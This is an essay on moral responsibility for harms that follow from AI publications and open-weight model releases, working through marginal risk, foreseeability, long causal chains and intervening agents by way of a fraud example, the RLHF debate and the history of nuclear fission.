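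Developers should report both figures. The comparison with current models estimates what one release would change, and the comparison with a fixed date shows how much risk has built up since then. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a whole class of models mainly needs the second figure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparison with existing models but says that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm could follow.

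The estimated harm from one release can be far smaller than the harm from a whole class of similar releases. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that releasing such models with open weights would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, compared with nobody releasing them. The guess is very uncertain, and the tenth such release would presumably cause far fewer deaths than the first. The author still thinks the benefits for safety research probably outweigh the deaths, so accepting that the marginal risk is huge doesn't settle whether to release a model.

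### When publication helps defenders more

A release may help both criminals and the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two effects.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Who those people are depends on what a researcher publishes. A new insight mainly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

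How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether a good defence exists and how quickly people can adopt it. Software companies can often fix a security hole within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, so publishing the hole often makes people safer. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, but the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

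Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the locks. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software for detecting fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging many genuine ones.

Releasing a detector can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect it. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

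Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so they do not conclude that researchers should publish less overall.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question suits a conference or a large company, whose rules many people follow. The argument is less convincing for a single researcher whose restraint nobody will copy, because she may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm. But she should at least check whether other researchers would hold back if they knew she would too.

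A researcher who argues that someone else would have caused all the harm can't fairly take full credit for the benefits, since someone else might have produced those too. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders may also be able to discover an idea for themselves, and large technology companies are often better placed to do so than criminals.

### The dispute over learning from human feedback

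Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, hoping it would be a step toward making much more capable systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

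Some people who worry about AI risk think research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more harm than good, because it made language models more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Paul Christiano defended his work on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that RLHF had not yet made much difference to profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He also argued that holding it back might only have postponed progress, with faster and more abrupt change once people realised what the models could do.

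Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also denied that RLHF was bound to appear. Well over a year had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other leading capabilities laboratory he knew of that had set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try.

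Under the sufficient-set test, Christiano's reply doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of ChatGPT's success if RLHF training contributed to the qualities people liked, because imitation was a backup. The reply is relevant to how much difference the research made. Habryka's observation about other laboratories is the right sort of evidence against it, but not conclusive, since those laboratories may have been slow only because nobody had yet shown them how popular a chatbot could be.

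Neither of them could measure how many months earlier RLHF arrived because of the research, and the argument in the research's favour depends on the same unknown number. If other people would have developed RLHF almost as soon, Christiano's work did little to hasten dangerous systems, but it also gave safety researchers little extra time with the technique. If the work brought RLHF forward by years, both effects were larger, and the dispute is about whether those years were more useful to the people making AI systems safe or to the people making them powerful.

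## Time and the length of the causal chain

Suppose the fraudster wrote to the pensioner in 2025, using an altered copy of Llama. The paper that introduced the transformer was eight years old by then, and its authors might say their contribution was too remote to matter. They could mean that eight years had passed, that other people's models came between the paper and the fraud, or that nobody in 2017 could have foreseen much of what happened.

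A long delay before a harm, a large number of people in the causal chain and difficulty in foreseeing the harm usually occur together, but not always. A bomb on a ten-year timer kills long after its maker has left, as the maker intended and without anyone else's involvement. A false rumour can pass through 20 people in an afternoon. A host who serves peanuts may kill a guest within minutes without having had any reason to expect it.

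### Years

When governments compare policies, they often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a fraud committed eight years after a paper came out would count about two-thirds as much as the same fraud committed on the day of publication.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, calls such a rate indefensible because a difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral". He and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the case in 1992. One of Parfit's examples is radiation that escapes and kills people. At 5% a year, one death next year would outweigh hundreds of millions of deaths in 400 years. (Parfit says a billion, but the compound rate gives a little under 300 million, which is quite absurd enough.)

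People who discount later harms usually do so for some reason other than the delay itself. Later harms are harder to predict, later people may be richer, and a small sum invested now could grow large enough to compensate them. Parfit accepts that these reasons sometimes hold, but none of them changes at a steady percentage per year, so we should weigh each one directly. If somebody will probably invent a remedy for radiation sickness, deaths in 400 years are less likely, but any that do occur matter as much as deaths tomorrow. Being able to compensate later victims cheaply is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay them, and nobody has set up a fund for people harmed by altered language models.

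A few philosophers hold that nearness in time strengthens some duties. Lloyd (2021) defends this view in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, and counts the duty to save people among those duties. He imagines someone who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many of the people he asked would disarm the one due in five days.

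Even if they are right, it makes little difference to AI research. Lloyd cites a 2003 survey in which the median respondent thought that saving 100 lives this year was as good as saving 324 lives a century later. Spread evenly over the century, that is a discount of about 1.2% a year, so a fraud eight years away would keep about 91% of its weight. The bunker case is also about failing to rescue people, whereas the complaint against a researcher is that she helped to harm people.

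Andreas Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, looks instead to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A parent has such a reason to put her own child first, and perhaps each generation owes more to its children than to its remote descendants. Parfit had already objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. A government may put its own citizens first in most things, but it shouldn't move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. In 2017 the pensioner was a stranger to the researchers who introduced the transformer, and would still have been one in 2025.

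As time passes, banks have longer to introduce a defence, so the harm becomes less likely. Records also disappear, which makes a contribution harder to prove. A company that still hosts a model has more time to act on complaints about it, so it may have less of an excuse than it had at the start.

### Links

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that causation itself comes in degrees, and that a contribution gets weaker with each event it passes through. He uses this to explain why an associate who revealed a firm's trade secrets is a much better candidate for the cause of the firm's loss today than Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, even though the crossing may be a necessary condition of that loss. On his view, an earlier person's responsibility can end because the chain has become too long, without any single event cutting it off. Helen Beebee's *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*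 (2013) sets out this view and criticizes it.

Moore allows that a large contribution, even after it has diminished along the causal chain, can still be larger than one closer to the outcome. This seems to fit the transformer, which we still mention when discussing today's chatbots, though we have forgotten dozens of later, smaller inventions.

Moore's own example of fading is less convincing. A streetcar driver speeds early in his journey and so reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls, injuring a passenger. Moore says that the speeding was too many events away from the injury to count. But suppose the driver had sped only over the last hundred yards, with hardly any events in between, and the extra speed had merely brought him to the tree at the wrong moment. The injury would still have been a coincidence, and we would be just as reluctant to blame the speeding for it. Speeding doesn't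 make a tree more likely to fall on a streetcar, and this explains the case better than the number of events does.

Beebee objects that people readily talk about the present effects of the Industrial Revolution or the British colonisation of Australia, and nobody replies that too much has happened since. Her more serious objection is that the fading cannot be measured. We can order the causes within a single chain, because every event between the later cause and the harm also lies between the earlier cause and the harm. But to say how much a contribution has faded, or to compare contributions in different cases, we would have to count the events in between, and events have no natural unit. A wedding can be counted as one event, as a few events such as an entrance, some hymns and a signature, or as many events, including every step the bride takes.

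No such measure would fit the law either. New Zealand allows Maori claims about government conduct going back to 1840, about 170 years before Beebee wrote. No single rate of fading could preserve a contribution for that long and also erase the driver's speeding in an hour.

The counting problem applies to AI research too, even though papers, models and altered models are fairly easy to count. The number of steps between two models doesn't measure how much of the earlier model's learning remains in the later one, because a model can keep nearly all of that learning through many generations or lose most of it in one.

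Larry Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, doubts that causing harm affects what a criminal deserves at all. Even accepting for the sake of argument that it does, he concludes that degrees of causation produce counterintuitive results. A fraudster who routes his message to a pensioner through 20 computers puts many more events between himself and her loss than one who sends it directly, but he is no less responsible for it.

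Only the order of the causes survives these criticisms. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, treats nearness as a relation between two causes on the same path, much as New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is. The company's release is nearer to the fraud than the researchers' paper, because the paper had its effect through the release. This doesn't make the paper's contribution small, and it gives us no way to compare the paper with a dataset that contributed to the fraud by a different path. In Abrams's view, a chain breaks when somebody further along absorbs the responsibility, never merely because the chain is long. Whether that happens depends on later people's choices.

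Ordinary psychology may partly explain the feeling that a distant cause must be a weak one. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports that people tend to judge the nearer cause in a chain less morally permissible and draw stronger causal conclusions when an action involves physical force. These findings don't show that such judgments are correct. A habit of judgment that works well for punches and collisions could easily mislead us about files, which people can copy perfectly for free.

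### The chance of harm along one chain

A better reason to care about the number of links is that each one might fail. Suppose a new training method leads to a fraud only if a company trains a model with it, the company releases the weights, somebody alters them, a fraudster finds the altered model, and a victim believes the fraudster. If each of these five steps has a 0.8 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

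The chance of fraud is higher for people further along the chain. When the company releases the weights, three steps remain, so the chance is about 0.51. It rises to 0.64 when the stranger publishes the altered model and 0.8 when the fraudster presses "send". The criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish wrote that a second actor whose action is necessary for the harm reduces its probability. Bazargan-Forward (2016) gives the arithmetic in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*. If the earlier act raises the chance of the later one by some fraction, and the later act raises the chance of harm by another, the product of the two fractions is smaller than either.

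These probabilities apply before the events happen. Once the pensioner has paid, all five have happened, and their earlier probabilities don't measure how much anyone contributed. A lower probability also doesn't always mean less blame. The philosopher Helen Frowe imagines a killer who finds his loaded gun heavy, takes out one of the six bullets, then fires and kills his victim. Removing the bullet made the death less likely, but he is no less responsible for it.

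Frowe also denies that adding participants must make an outcome less likely. One runner carrying a baton may collapse before the finish, but four runners in a relay will probably get it there, because each has less to do. AI development works in much the same way, since each contributor leaves less for the next person to do. The fraudster could not have invented the method, trained the model and altered it by himself, or at least his chance of doing so would have been far below 0.33.

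Like relay runners, the researchers and the company wanted others to take up what they passed on. The researchers wanted companies to use their method, and the company wanted strangers to adapt its model. But relay runners also all want the baton to arrive, whereas the researchers and the company presumably didn't want a fraud. The first three of the five steps could go ahead without anybody wanting the harm.

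The earlier act can even be riskier than the later one. To adapt an example of Bazargan-Forward's, suppose there is a 95% chance that a released tool reaches a skilled criminal, who would succeed 95% of the time, and a 5% chance that it reaches a clumsy one, who would succeed 5% of the time. The release then carries a risk of about 90.5% (90.25% through the skilled criminal and 0.25% through the clumsy one). If the clumsy criminal gets the tool, his attempt carries a risk of only 5%.

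### Many chains from one paper

A widely used method has many more routes to harm than the two in that example. Suppose 200 routes lead from a paper to possible harms, through different companies, models and criminals. Each route might need five steps, each with a 0.4 chance of happening, which gives the whole route a chance of about 0.01. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one ends in harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

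The paper is then more likely to contribute to some harm than the stranger's altered model, which had a 0.64 chance when he published it. But the paper's chance of contributing to any particular harm is still only 0.01. The chance of some harm and the chance of a particular harm are both correct, and they matter for different decisions. The authors can't warn the pensioner, because she is one of 200 possible victims and they don't know who she is. They also can't defend publication by saying that harm was unlikely, if they only mean that each particular way it could happen was unlikely.

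The same arithmetic applies to benefits, which may have many more than 200 routes. The calculation gives the chance that the paper will contribute to a harm, which is different from the chance that withholding it would have prevented one. If an equally good method was already public, most of the 200 routes would have stayed open without the paper.

The chance of at least one harm depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Suppose every route depends on one shared condition, such as the method still working in very large models, and that condition has a 0.2 chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 0.05 chance of ending in harm, so each route's overall chance is still 0.01. But the chance of at least one harm can't be higher than 0.2, however many routes there are, because none of them ends in harm if the condition isn't met.

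| How the 200 routes are related | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.87 | 2 |
| All depend on one condition with a 0.2 chance | 0.20 | 2 |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.01 | 2 |

The expected number of harms is two in every row, because it is the sum of the 200 chances of 0.01, however the routes are related. If the routes depend heavily on one another, the authors will probably contribute to no harm, but there is a small chance that they will contribute to a lot of it. With the shared condition, they should expect about ten harms if the method works in large models.

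The real routes from a published method to harm are surely related, since many of them run through the same few open models and a single good defence could close dozens at once. Anyone who claims that a method's many users make some harm nearly certain therefore needs evidence that those users don't all depend on the same thing. A shared condition can also stop being uncertain. Once everyone knows that the method works in large models, each route has a 0.05 chance of leading to harm, and the chance of at least one harm is over 0.99. Someone who publishes an improvement to the method at that point faces a much higher chance that harm will follow than the inventors did, although she may have contributed less.

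### What contributors could have known

Unlike the number of years or links in the chain, foresight matters in itself, though it affects blame and not causation. Frowe suspects that it explains much of our leniency toward distant contributors. A shop assistant who sells a gun usually doesn't know that somebody will use it in a robbery, whereas a friend who lends the robber a gun for that purpose does. The shop assistant is normally further back in the chain, but we excuse him because he didn't know.

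According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal test of foreseeability is whether a person could foresee the harm when she acted. People who publish basic research can differ greatly in their ability to foresee harm, as three cases from the history of science and AI show.

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. They had been looking for elements close to uranium or heavier, and had no good reason to expect a weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard had reason to, because he had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If a splitting uranium atom gave off more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other atoms, and the process might release a huge amount of energy very quickly.

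On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and suggested that physicists might have to keep such results secret. Joliot's group still reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April that it releases more than three on average. That number was somewhat too high, but it made a chain reaction look possible. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium explosives.

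When Joliot's group published, its members knew what the measurement meant, a colleague had told them in writing why it was dangerous, and war in Europe was plainly possible. They could still reasonably doubt that anyone would build a bomb. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, put the probability at about 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Rabi was surely right, since the size of a possible harm matters as much as its probability.

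"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented a better translation system, tested it on analysing the grammar of English sentences, and proposed extending it to images, audio and video. The team behind it could have foreseen, at least in general terms, that fraudsters would use better machine translation to write to victims in other countries, because fraudsters already used whatever translation software they could get. The team had little reason to expect most of the other later harms, such as malware that gets its commands from a model, because the language models of the time could barely produce a sensible page.

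Someone who publishes a cheaper way to fine-tune models in 2026 can look up what people did with the methods it replaces. They removed the safeguards from thousands of models and altered image models to produce sexual images of children and of real women. She can't know who will misuse her method or whom they will hurt, but she has good reason to expect that somebody will use it for one of these purposes. She may also be able to learn more by testing, as OpenAI did when it trained its own model for misuse before releasing the weights. A reasonable person is expected to foresee what she could learn from a test she can afford, though a university student with one graphics card can't afford much testing.

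Foresight supports blame when a contributor could have expected a kind of harm that her own work in particular would make easier. Everyone who publishes AI research in 2026 can foresee that somebody will do something bad with AI, just as every knife maker can foresee a stabbing. But that prediction applies equally to a fine-tuning method and to a paper that corrects a misprint, so it gives nobody a reason to withhold one and publish the other.

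### Whether the outcome was still open

Nefsky's conditions for helping also have to apply at the time of the act, because they require the outcome to still be open. An outcome that has happened can no longer fail to happen, so if we applied the conditions afterwards, nobody would ever count as having helped, including the people who poured their water into the cart.

Judging a release from too early a date also gives the wrong answer. In January it may be uncertain whether anyone will publish a model good enough for fraud. If one company releases such a model in March and thousands of people download it, an equally good release from another company in May adds little or nothing to what fraudsters can get. Comparing the May release with what was available in January would overstate its contribution, just as comparing it with what is available in 2026 would understate it.

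After a long delay, it is easy to overlook that a paper can matter by changing when an advance arrives, even if somebody else would eventually have made it. Somebody would very probably have invented an architecture about as good as the transformer by now, but that does not make the 2017 paper superfluous. In 2017 it was still uncertain when such an architecture would arrive and how many people would have it in the meantime. Many of the later alternatives were also attempts to improve on the transformer, so they are poor evidence of what people would have built without it.

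Whether an outcome is open depends on the facts, while foresight depends on what the contributor could know about them. If a rival has secretly finished an equally good model and nothing can now stop its release, a company unaware of this may overestimate how much its own decision matters. The company's release may then be superfluous in Nefsky's sense, but the company can't claim credit for having reasoned that it was.

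In the spring of 1939 the situation was changing from week to week. Fermi and Szilard had each sent findings like Joliot's to an American journal and asked it to delay publication. When they proposed that the Paris group do the same, Joliot answered that the idea was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work. Szilard's side thought that work was much less revealing. While they were still withholding their own papers, the most important numbers might still have stayed private, so Joliot's April paper helped to spread the knowledge. Once he had refused to wait, the Americans published too, but their papers probably did much less to spread it, although they reported much the same thing.

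In 1940, when an atomic bomb was still years away, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. He did so at Szilard's urging. German physicists got a less favorable result for graphite and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

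## Other people's free choices

The researchers and the company had never met the stranger or the fraudster whose decisions led from their work to the pensioner losing her savings, and could not control them. Both are intervening agents, people whose own free choices come between an earlier act and the harm. Many people think a choice like the fraudster's removes responsibility from everyone before him, even if the harm was likely and few steps led to it.

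### Hart and Honoré's principle

Hart and Honoré gave this idea its best-known form, and English and American law accept versions of it. As Bazargan-Forward quotes them, a second person's act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second person

- acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts,
- was not acting in concert with the first, and
- intended the harm that occurred, or recklessly courted it.

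The fraudster meets all three conditions. The stranger probably does too, since anyone who trains a model to imitate grandchildren in trouble is at least risking that it will be used for fraud. Under the principle, either person's choice would therefore be enough to relieve the researchers and the company of responsibility. The principle would not relieve a company that had agreed to share the fraudster's takings. It also would not apply if the only person in between had been careless, like the users who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless.

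According to Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained*, Hart and Honoré based the principle on what they took to be the common-sense view of human action. On that view, a free choice is an uncaused cause that starts a new chain of events, so earlier actions don't count as causes of what follows. If I drop a cigarette in some brambles and somebody pours petrol there before it goes out, that person caused the fire, not me.

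This reason would also excuse people who should be held responsible. Hart and Honoré did not want a later careless act to break the causal chain. If a careless driver injures a man and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, they thought the driver should still answer for the result. They called careless acts "non-voluntary" because the doctor didn't intend the harm. Knobe and Shapiro reply that the doctor acted freely, if incompetently, so if free acts have no causes, the doctor's careless act has none either. They are right, so the reason would excuse the driver as well as the researchers.

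### An uncaused choice still needs a tool

The reason given for the principle also doesn't match it. If the reason were sound, it would show that the earlier person had not contributed at all, whereas the principle is that the earlier person is not responsible.

Most philosophers accept that other people can influence what we decide, and Bazargan-Forward notes that even most of those with the strongest views about free will do so. The exceptions include Jean-Paul Sartre and the medieval theologian Duns Scotus, who thought that nothing outside a free decision can cause it.

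Even if Sartre was right and nothing caused the fraudster's decision, the model still contributed to the fraud. Both were among the conditions that together were enough for the loss, and the decision would not have been enough without the model. Similarly, the petrol would not have caught fire without the smouldering cigarette, whether or not anything caused the decision to pour it. A free choice could remove an earlier act from the set of conditions only if the act worked entirely by influencing that choice, as a speech might if it gave the fraudster the idea. Papers, models and datasets mostly supply the means to carry out a choice.

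The people whose research, models or tools the fraudster used therefore can't deny having contributed just because the fraudster chose freely. They can only argue that this choice reduces or removes their responsibility, and that claim needs a moral argument.

### Does every person in between reduce responsibility?

Supporters of the idea have found such an argument hard to supply. Kadish, who defended a version of Hart and Honoré's view in criminal law, observed that we judge recklessness differently when the danger comes from another person rather than from nature. He called this part of "an ingrained view of the world" and admitted that its origin is "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation". In his 1985 essay "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", Michael Zimmerman asked whether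 the second person's choice reduces the first person's responsibility, and most later writers have asked the same question.

The philosopher Adam Hosein takes a moderate view, on which a person is less responsible for a harm the more people intervene before it happens and the more freely each of them acts. Unlike Moore's fading contribution, which weakens with every event, responsibility on Hosein's view weakens only when somebody makes a choice. If a Nazi officer forces a mayor to shoot a citizen by threatening to shoot several more, the mayor's choice hardly reduces the officer's responsibility, because the mayor has so little freedom. Hosein was writing about war, and wanted to explain why a country defending itself may not kill the civilians who make weapons for an unjust attack, although it may kill the soldiers who use them.

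Frowe replies with two cases. In the first, Fuel, ten people find a tiny fire about to burn out in a house and decide to make it bigger. They pass logs along a line, and the person at the end throws them on the fire. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and will die if the fire grows large enough. She can save herself only by killing one of the ten, and killing any of them would be enough.

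Under Hosein's principle, the person who throws the logs is the most responsible, the next person a little less, and so on back to the tenth. If the line were long enough, the owner would no longer be allowed to defend herself against the people furthest back. Frowe finds this implausible, and her second case, Circle, shows why. The same ten people, with the same knowledge and aim, stand in a ring around the fire and each throw logs on it. Nobody stands between anyone else and the fire, so all ten are fully responsible. The owner's right to defend herself against a particular person can't depend on whether her attackers chose to stand in a line or a ring.

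Frowe also points out that Hosein's principle has to apply at the time of the contribution. If responsibility fell only after other people had intervened, a weapons maker would be fully responsible while making the weapon and less responsible once somebody had used it. A company could make the equally absurd claim that its responsibility for releasing a model shrank on the day a criminal first misused it.

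The comparison between the two cases seems to refute the view that position matters in itself. It doesn't show that everyone in a chain is equally responsible, because Frowe made her ten people alike in every other way. In most real chains people differ, and she thinks those differences explain the intuition that position matters. People further back, such as a shop assistant who sells a gun to a stranger, usually know less about what will happen. Force against them is also seldom necessary, because stopping somebody closer to the harm is enough. When we imagine a gun passing through a long series of hands, we tend to assume both things without noticing.

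The argument about war also concerns a very high threshold of responsibility. Someone may bear too little responsibility for a threat to be a legitimate target but still deserve criticism or owe the victim money.

### Full blame for another person's act

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) goes further than Frowe. In one example, a man called Stringer wants another man, Mouzone, dead. Mouzone murdered someone loved by a third man, Omar, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

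In a second version, Stringer fires the gun himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing Mouzone, and succeeds. Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions.

The argument depends on how little people control directly. When Stringer shoots, he directly controls only the movement of his finger, and the result also depends on the gun and the bullet. When he talks to Omar, he directly controls only the movement of his lips and tongue. In both cases, he made the movement because he expected it to lead to Mouzone's death, and it did so in the way he expected. If he is responsible for the death that follows from moving his finger, he should be equally responsible for the death that follows from speaking.

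Blomberg argues that Stringer is to blame for the killing Omar carried out. He agrees that one person's blame can't rest on another's bad attitudes, but Stringer's rests on his own. This doesn't reduce Omar's blame. Both men are fully to blame, where "fully" means without excuse and in proportion to the harm each intended and foresaw, not "solely". Blomberg adds that Stringer may also have wronged Omar by making him a killer.

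Some philosophers hold a person responsible for someone else's act only if the first person authorized it or the two acted together. Blomberg rejects both requirements. His fictional case of Stringer and Omar is convincing on this point, since Omar doesn't know that Stringer wants anything from him. One of his real examples is publishing the names of political activists online so that strangers will harass them, which requires no contact between the publisher and the harassers.

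But Stringer intended the killing. Blomberg says that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's wrongdoing is also responsible for it, but only partly to blame. On his account, someone who publishes an adapter so that strangers will make nude pictures of a particular woman can be fully to blame for the pictures, while a company that releases a general image model without checking what it can do is partly to blame at most.

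### What the wrongdoer does to the enabler

Most of us still feel that the fraudster is worse than the company. Bazargan-Forward offers a reason for this that does not depend on the mysterious intuition, by asking whether the earlier person's existence makes the wrongdoer's conduct worse, rather than whether the later wrongdoer makes the earlier person's conduct less bad.

An employee of a construction company carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. If she escapes, the property's owners can fairly demand compensation from the employee. But he owes them nothing until she decides to use the keys. Suppose he remembers the keys after he gets home, checks the security camera and sees her walking toward the bulldozer. Whether his mistake contributes to a crime now depends on her decision, and he can only watch.

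By leaving the keys, the employee gave the thief an opportunity she wanted, but he could not make her steal anything. When she took the bulldozer, she made him a contributor to damage he did not want. She therefore wronged the owners of the property, and she also wronged the employee by using his act for a purpose he rejects and making him answer for the result.

The vandal also depended on the employee, and may have been watching from her hiding place, hoping he would forget the keys. Bazargan-Forward accepts that each needed the other, but only the vandal used the other's act for a purpose the other rejected.

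In a companion case, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake when a gale is forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. He owes as much as in the first case, but nobody has wronged him. The comparison also shows that the vandal's wrong against him does not excuse him, because he is equally careless in both cases.

In the pensioner's case, the company could use this argument against the fraudster, but not as a defence to the pensioner's claim. If the company released the model without reasonable checks, the fraudster has made it answerable for a theft it never wanted, and it would be fair to recover the money from him first. A licence that forbids fraud helps show that the company rejected such uses, but it doesn't show that the company took enough care.

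Bazargan-Forward's argument needs some adjustment before it fits AI research. It deliberately excludes cases where the harm would have happened even without the earlier act. We could use the sufficient-set test instead, because the vandal would have made the employee a contributor even if another bulldozer had been next door with its keys in. The argument also covers only conduct that was wrong because it risked enabling a crime. If the researchers acted reasonably in publishing their method, the fraudster's crime does not make them liable for anything.

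### Contributors who share no plan with the user

Most of these examples involve someone who wanted the harm or knew about it, which is usually not true of people who publish AI research. The table shows how far each example applies to the pensioner's case.

| Example | The earlier person's position | Nearest match in the pensioner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding the fire, in a line or a ring | Wanted the fire, knew the owner would die, and acted with the others | Nobody |
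| Telling Omar the truth | Wanted the death but had no plan with the killer | The stranger, if he altered the model so that others would commit fraud |
| Lending a gun to a man who has said he will kill somebody | Knew the use but did not want it | The stranger, if he knew what his customers would do and did not care |
| Leaving the keys in the bulldozer | Careless about a foreseeable crime | The company, if it released the model without reasonable checks |

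The third example is also Frowe's. A man who intends to commit a murder has lost his gun, and he nags a friend into lending him one. The friend doesn't share his aim and only wants the nagging to stop, but even Hosein agrees that the intended victim may kill the friend in self-defence if there is no other way to survive.

Knowing how a contribution will be used is therefore enough for serious responsibility, even without a shared plan. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque disagrees, arguing that indirect contributors are liable to defensive killing only if they control the killer or commit the wrong jointly with others. Frowe answers with the example of a man in Nazi Germany who is about to report that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman. He will not take part in the raid, he commands nobody, and half a dozen officials will have to make decisions before the woman reaches a camp. Surely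 she may still kill him if that is the only way to stop him. If we call him a joint perpetrator to save Haque's rule, the rule will also cover many other people, including those who knowingly supply weapons.

None of the examples matches the researchers who wrote the paper. They had no plan with the fraudster, didn't want the fraud and knew of no particular person who intended one. The line and the ring show only that the researchers can't excuse themselves by pointing out that someone else acted after them. They are surely less responsible than the fraudster, but that is because they intended nothing bad, could foresee less and perhaps acted reasonably in publishing the method. Those excuses would be just as good if no one had acted between them and the pensioner. The researchers would lose them if the fraudster had written to explain what he wanted the method for and they had sent him the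 code.

### How people judge manipulated agents

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about intervening agents need to know what produces those intuitions. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 online participants. Every participant read one of six short stories in which one event leads to another and somebody dies.

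In one of Murray and Lombrozo's six stories, a man called Cedric is having breakfast at an outdoor bistro. Something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, the businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backward and is killed. Murray and Lombrozo varied who or what dropped the object and what each participant intended. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each participant was morally responsible, acted freely, deserved blame and caused the death. The figures below are averages of those four ratings across all six stories.

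The businessman and his counterparts in the other stories scored 5.7 in the version where he killed Cedric on purpose after a pigeon dropped a nut in his coffee. They scored 3.5 in the version where a tourist dropped in a drug that made him want to kill. The remaining experiments tested possible reasons for the difference separately. It made no significant difference whether the earlier cause was a human being or an animal, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether that person foresaw the businessman's reaction.

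The largest reduction came from what Murray and Lombrozo call bypassing, or going around a person's normal reasoning, as the drug did. In the seventh experiment, the tourist always planned Cedric's death. A businessman who meant to kill scored 3.6 if the tourist used the drug and 5.4 if the tourist only predicted how he would react to hot coffee. Supplying a tool doesn't bypass the user's reasoning, so most people would presumably hold the fraudster fully responsible whatever they thought of the company.

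The ratings given to the earlier person are more relevant here. In the sixth experiment, the tourist foresaw the whole sequence in every version. When he meant only to fluster the businessman, his rating was 5.7 if the businessman foresaw Cedric's death but didn't intend it, and 5.1 if the businessman intended it. When the tourist also wanted Cedric dead, his ratings were 6.3 and 6.1.

A later person's bad intention therefore makes people only slightly more lenient toward the earlier person, and the ratings stayed well above the midpoint of 4. This is far from the complete relief that Hart and Honoré described. The result also counts against part of Frowe's explanation. The tourist foresaw exactly as much in both versions, so differences in foresight can't be the only source of the leniency.

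One version of the fifth experiment is closer to the position of somebody who publishes a tool. The tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump up, but he didn't intend it and had no idea that anybody would die. The tourist's rating was 4.5, just above the midpoint, if the businessman merely foresaw the death, and 3.9, just below it, if the businessman intended it.

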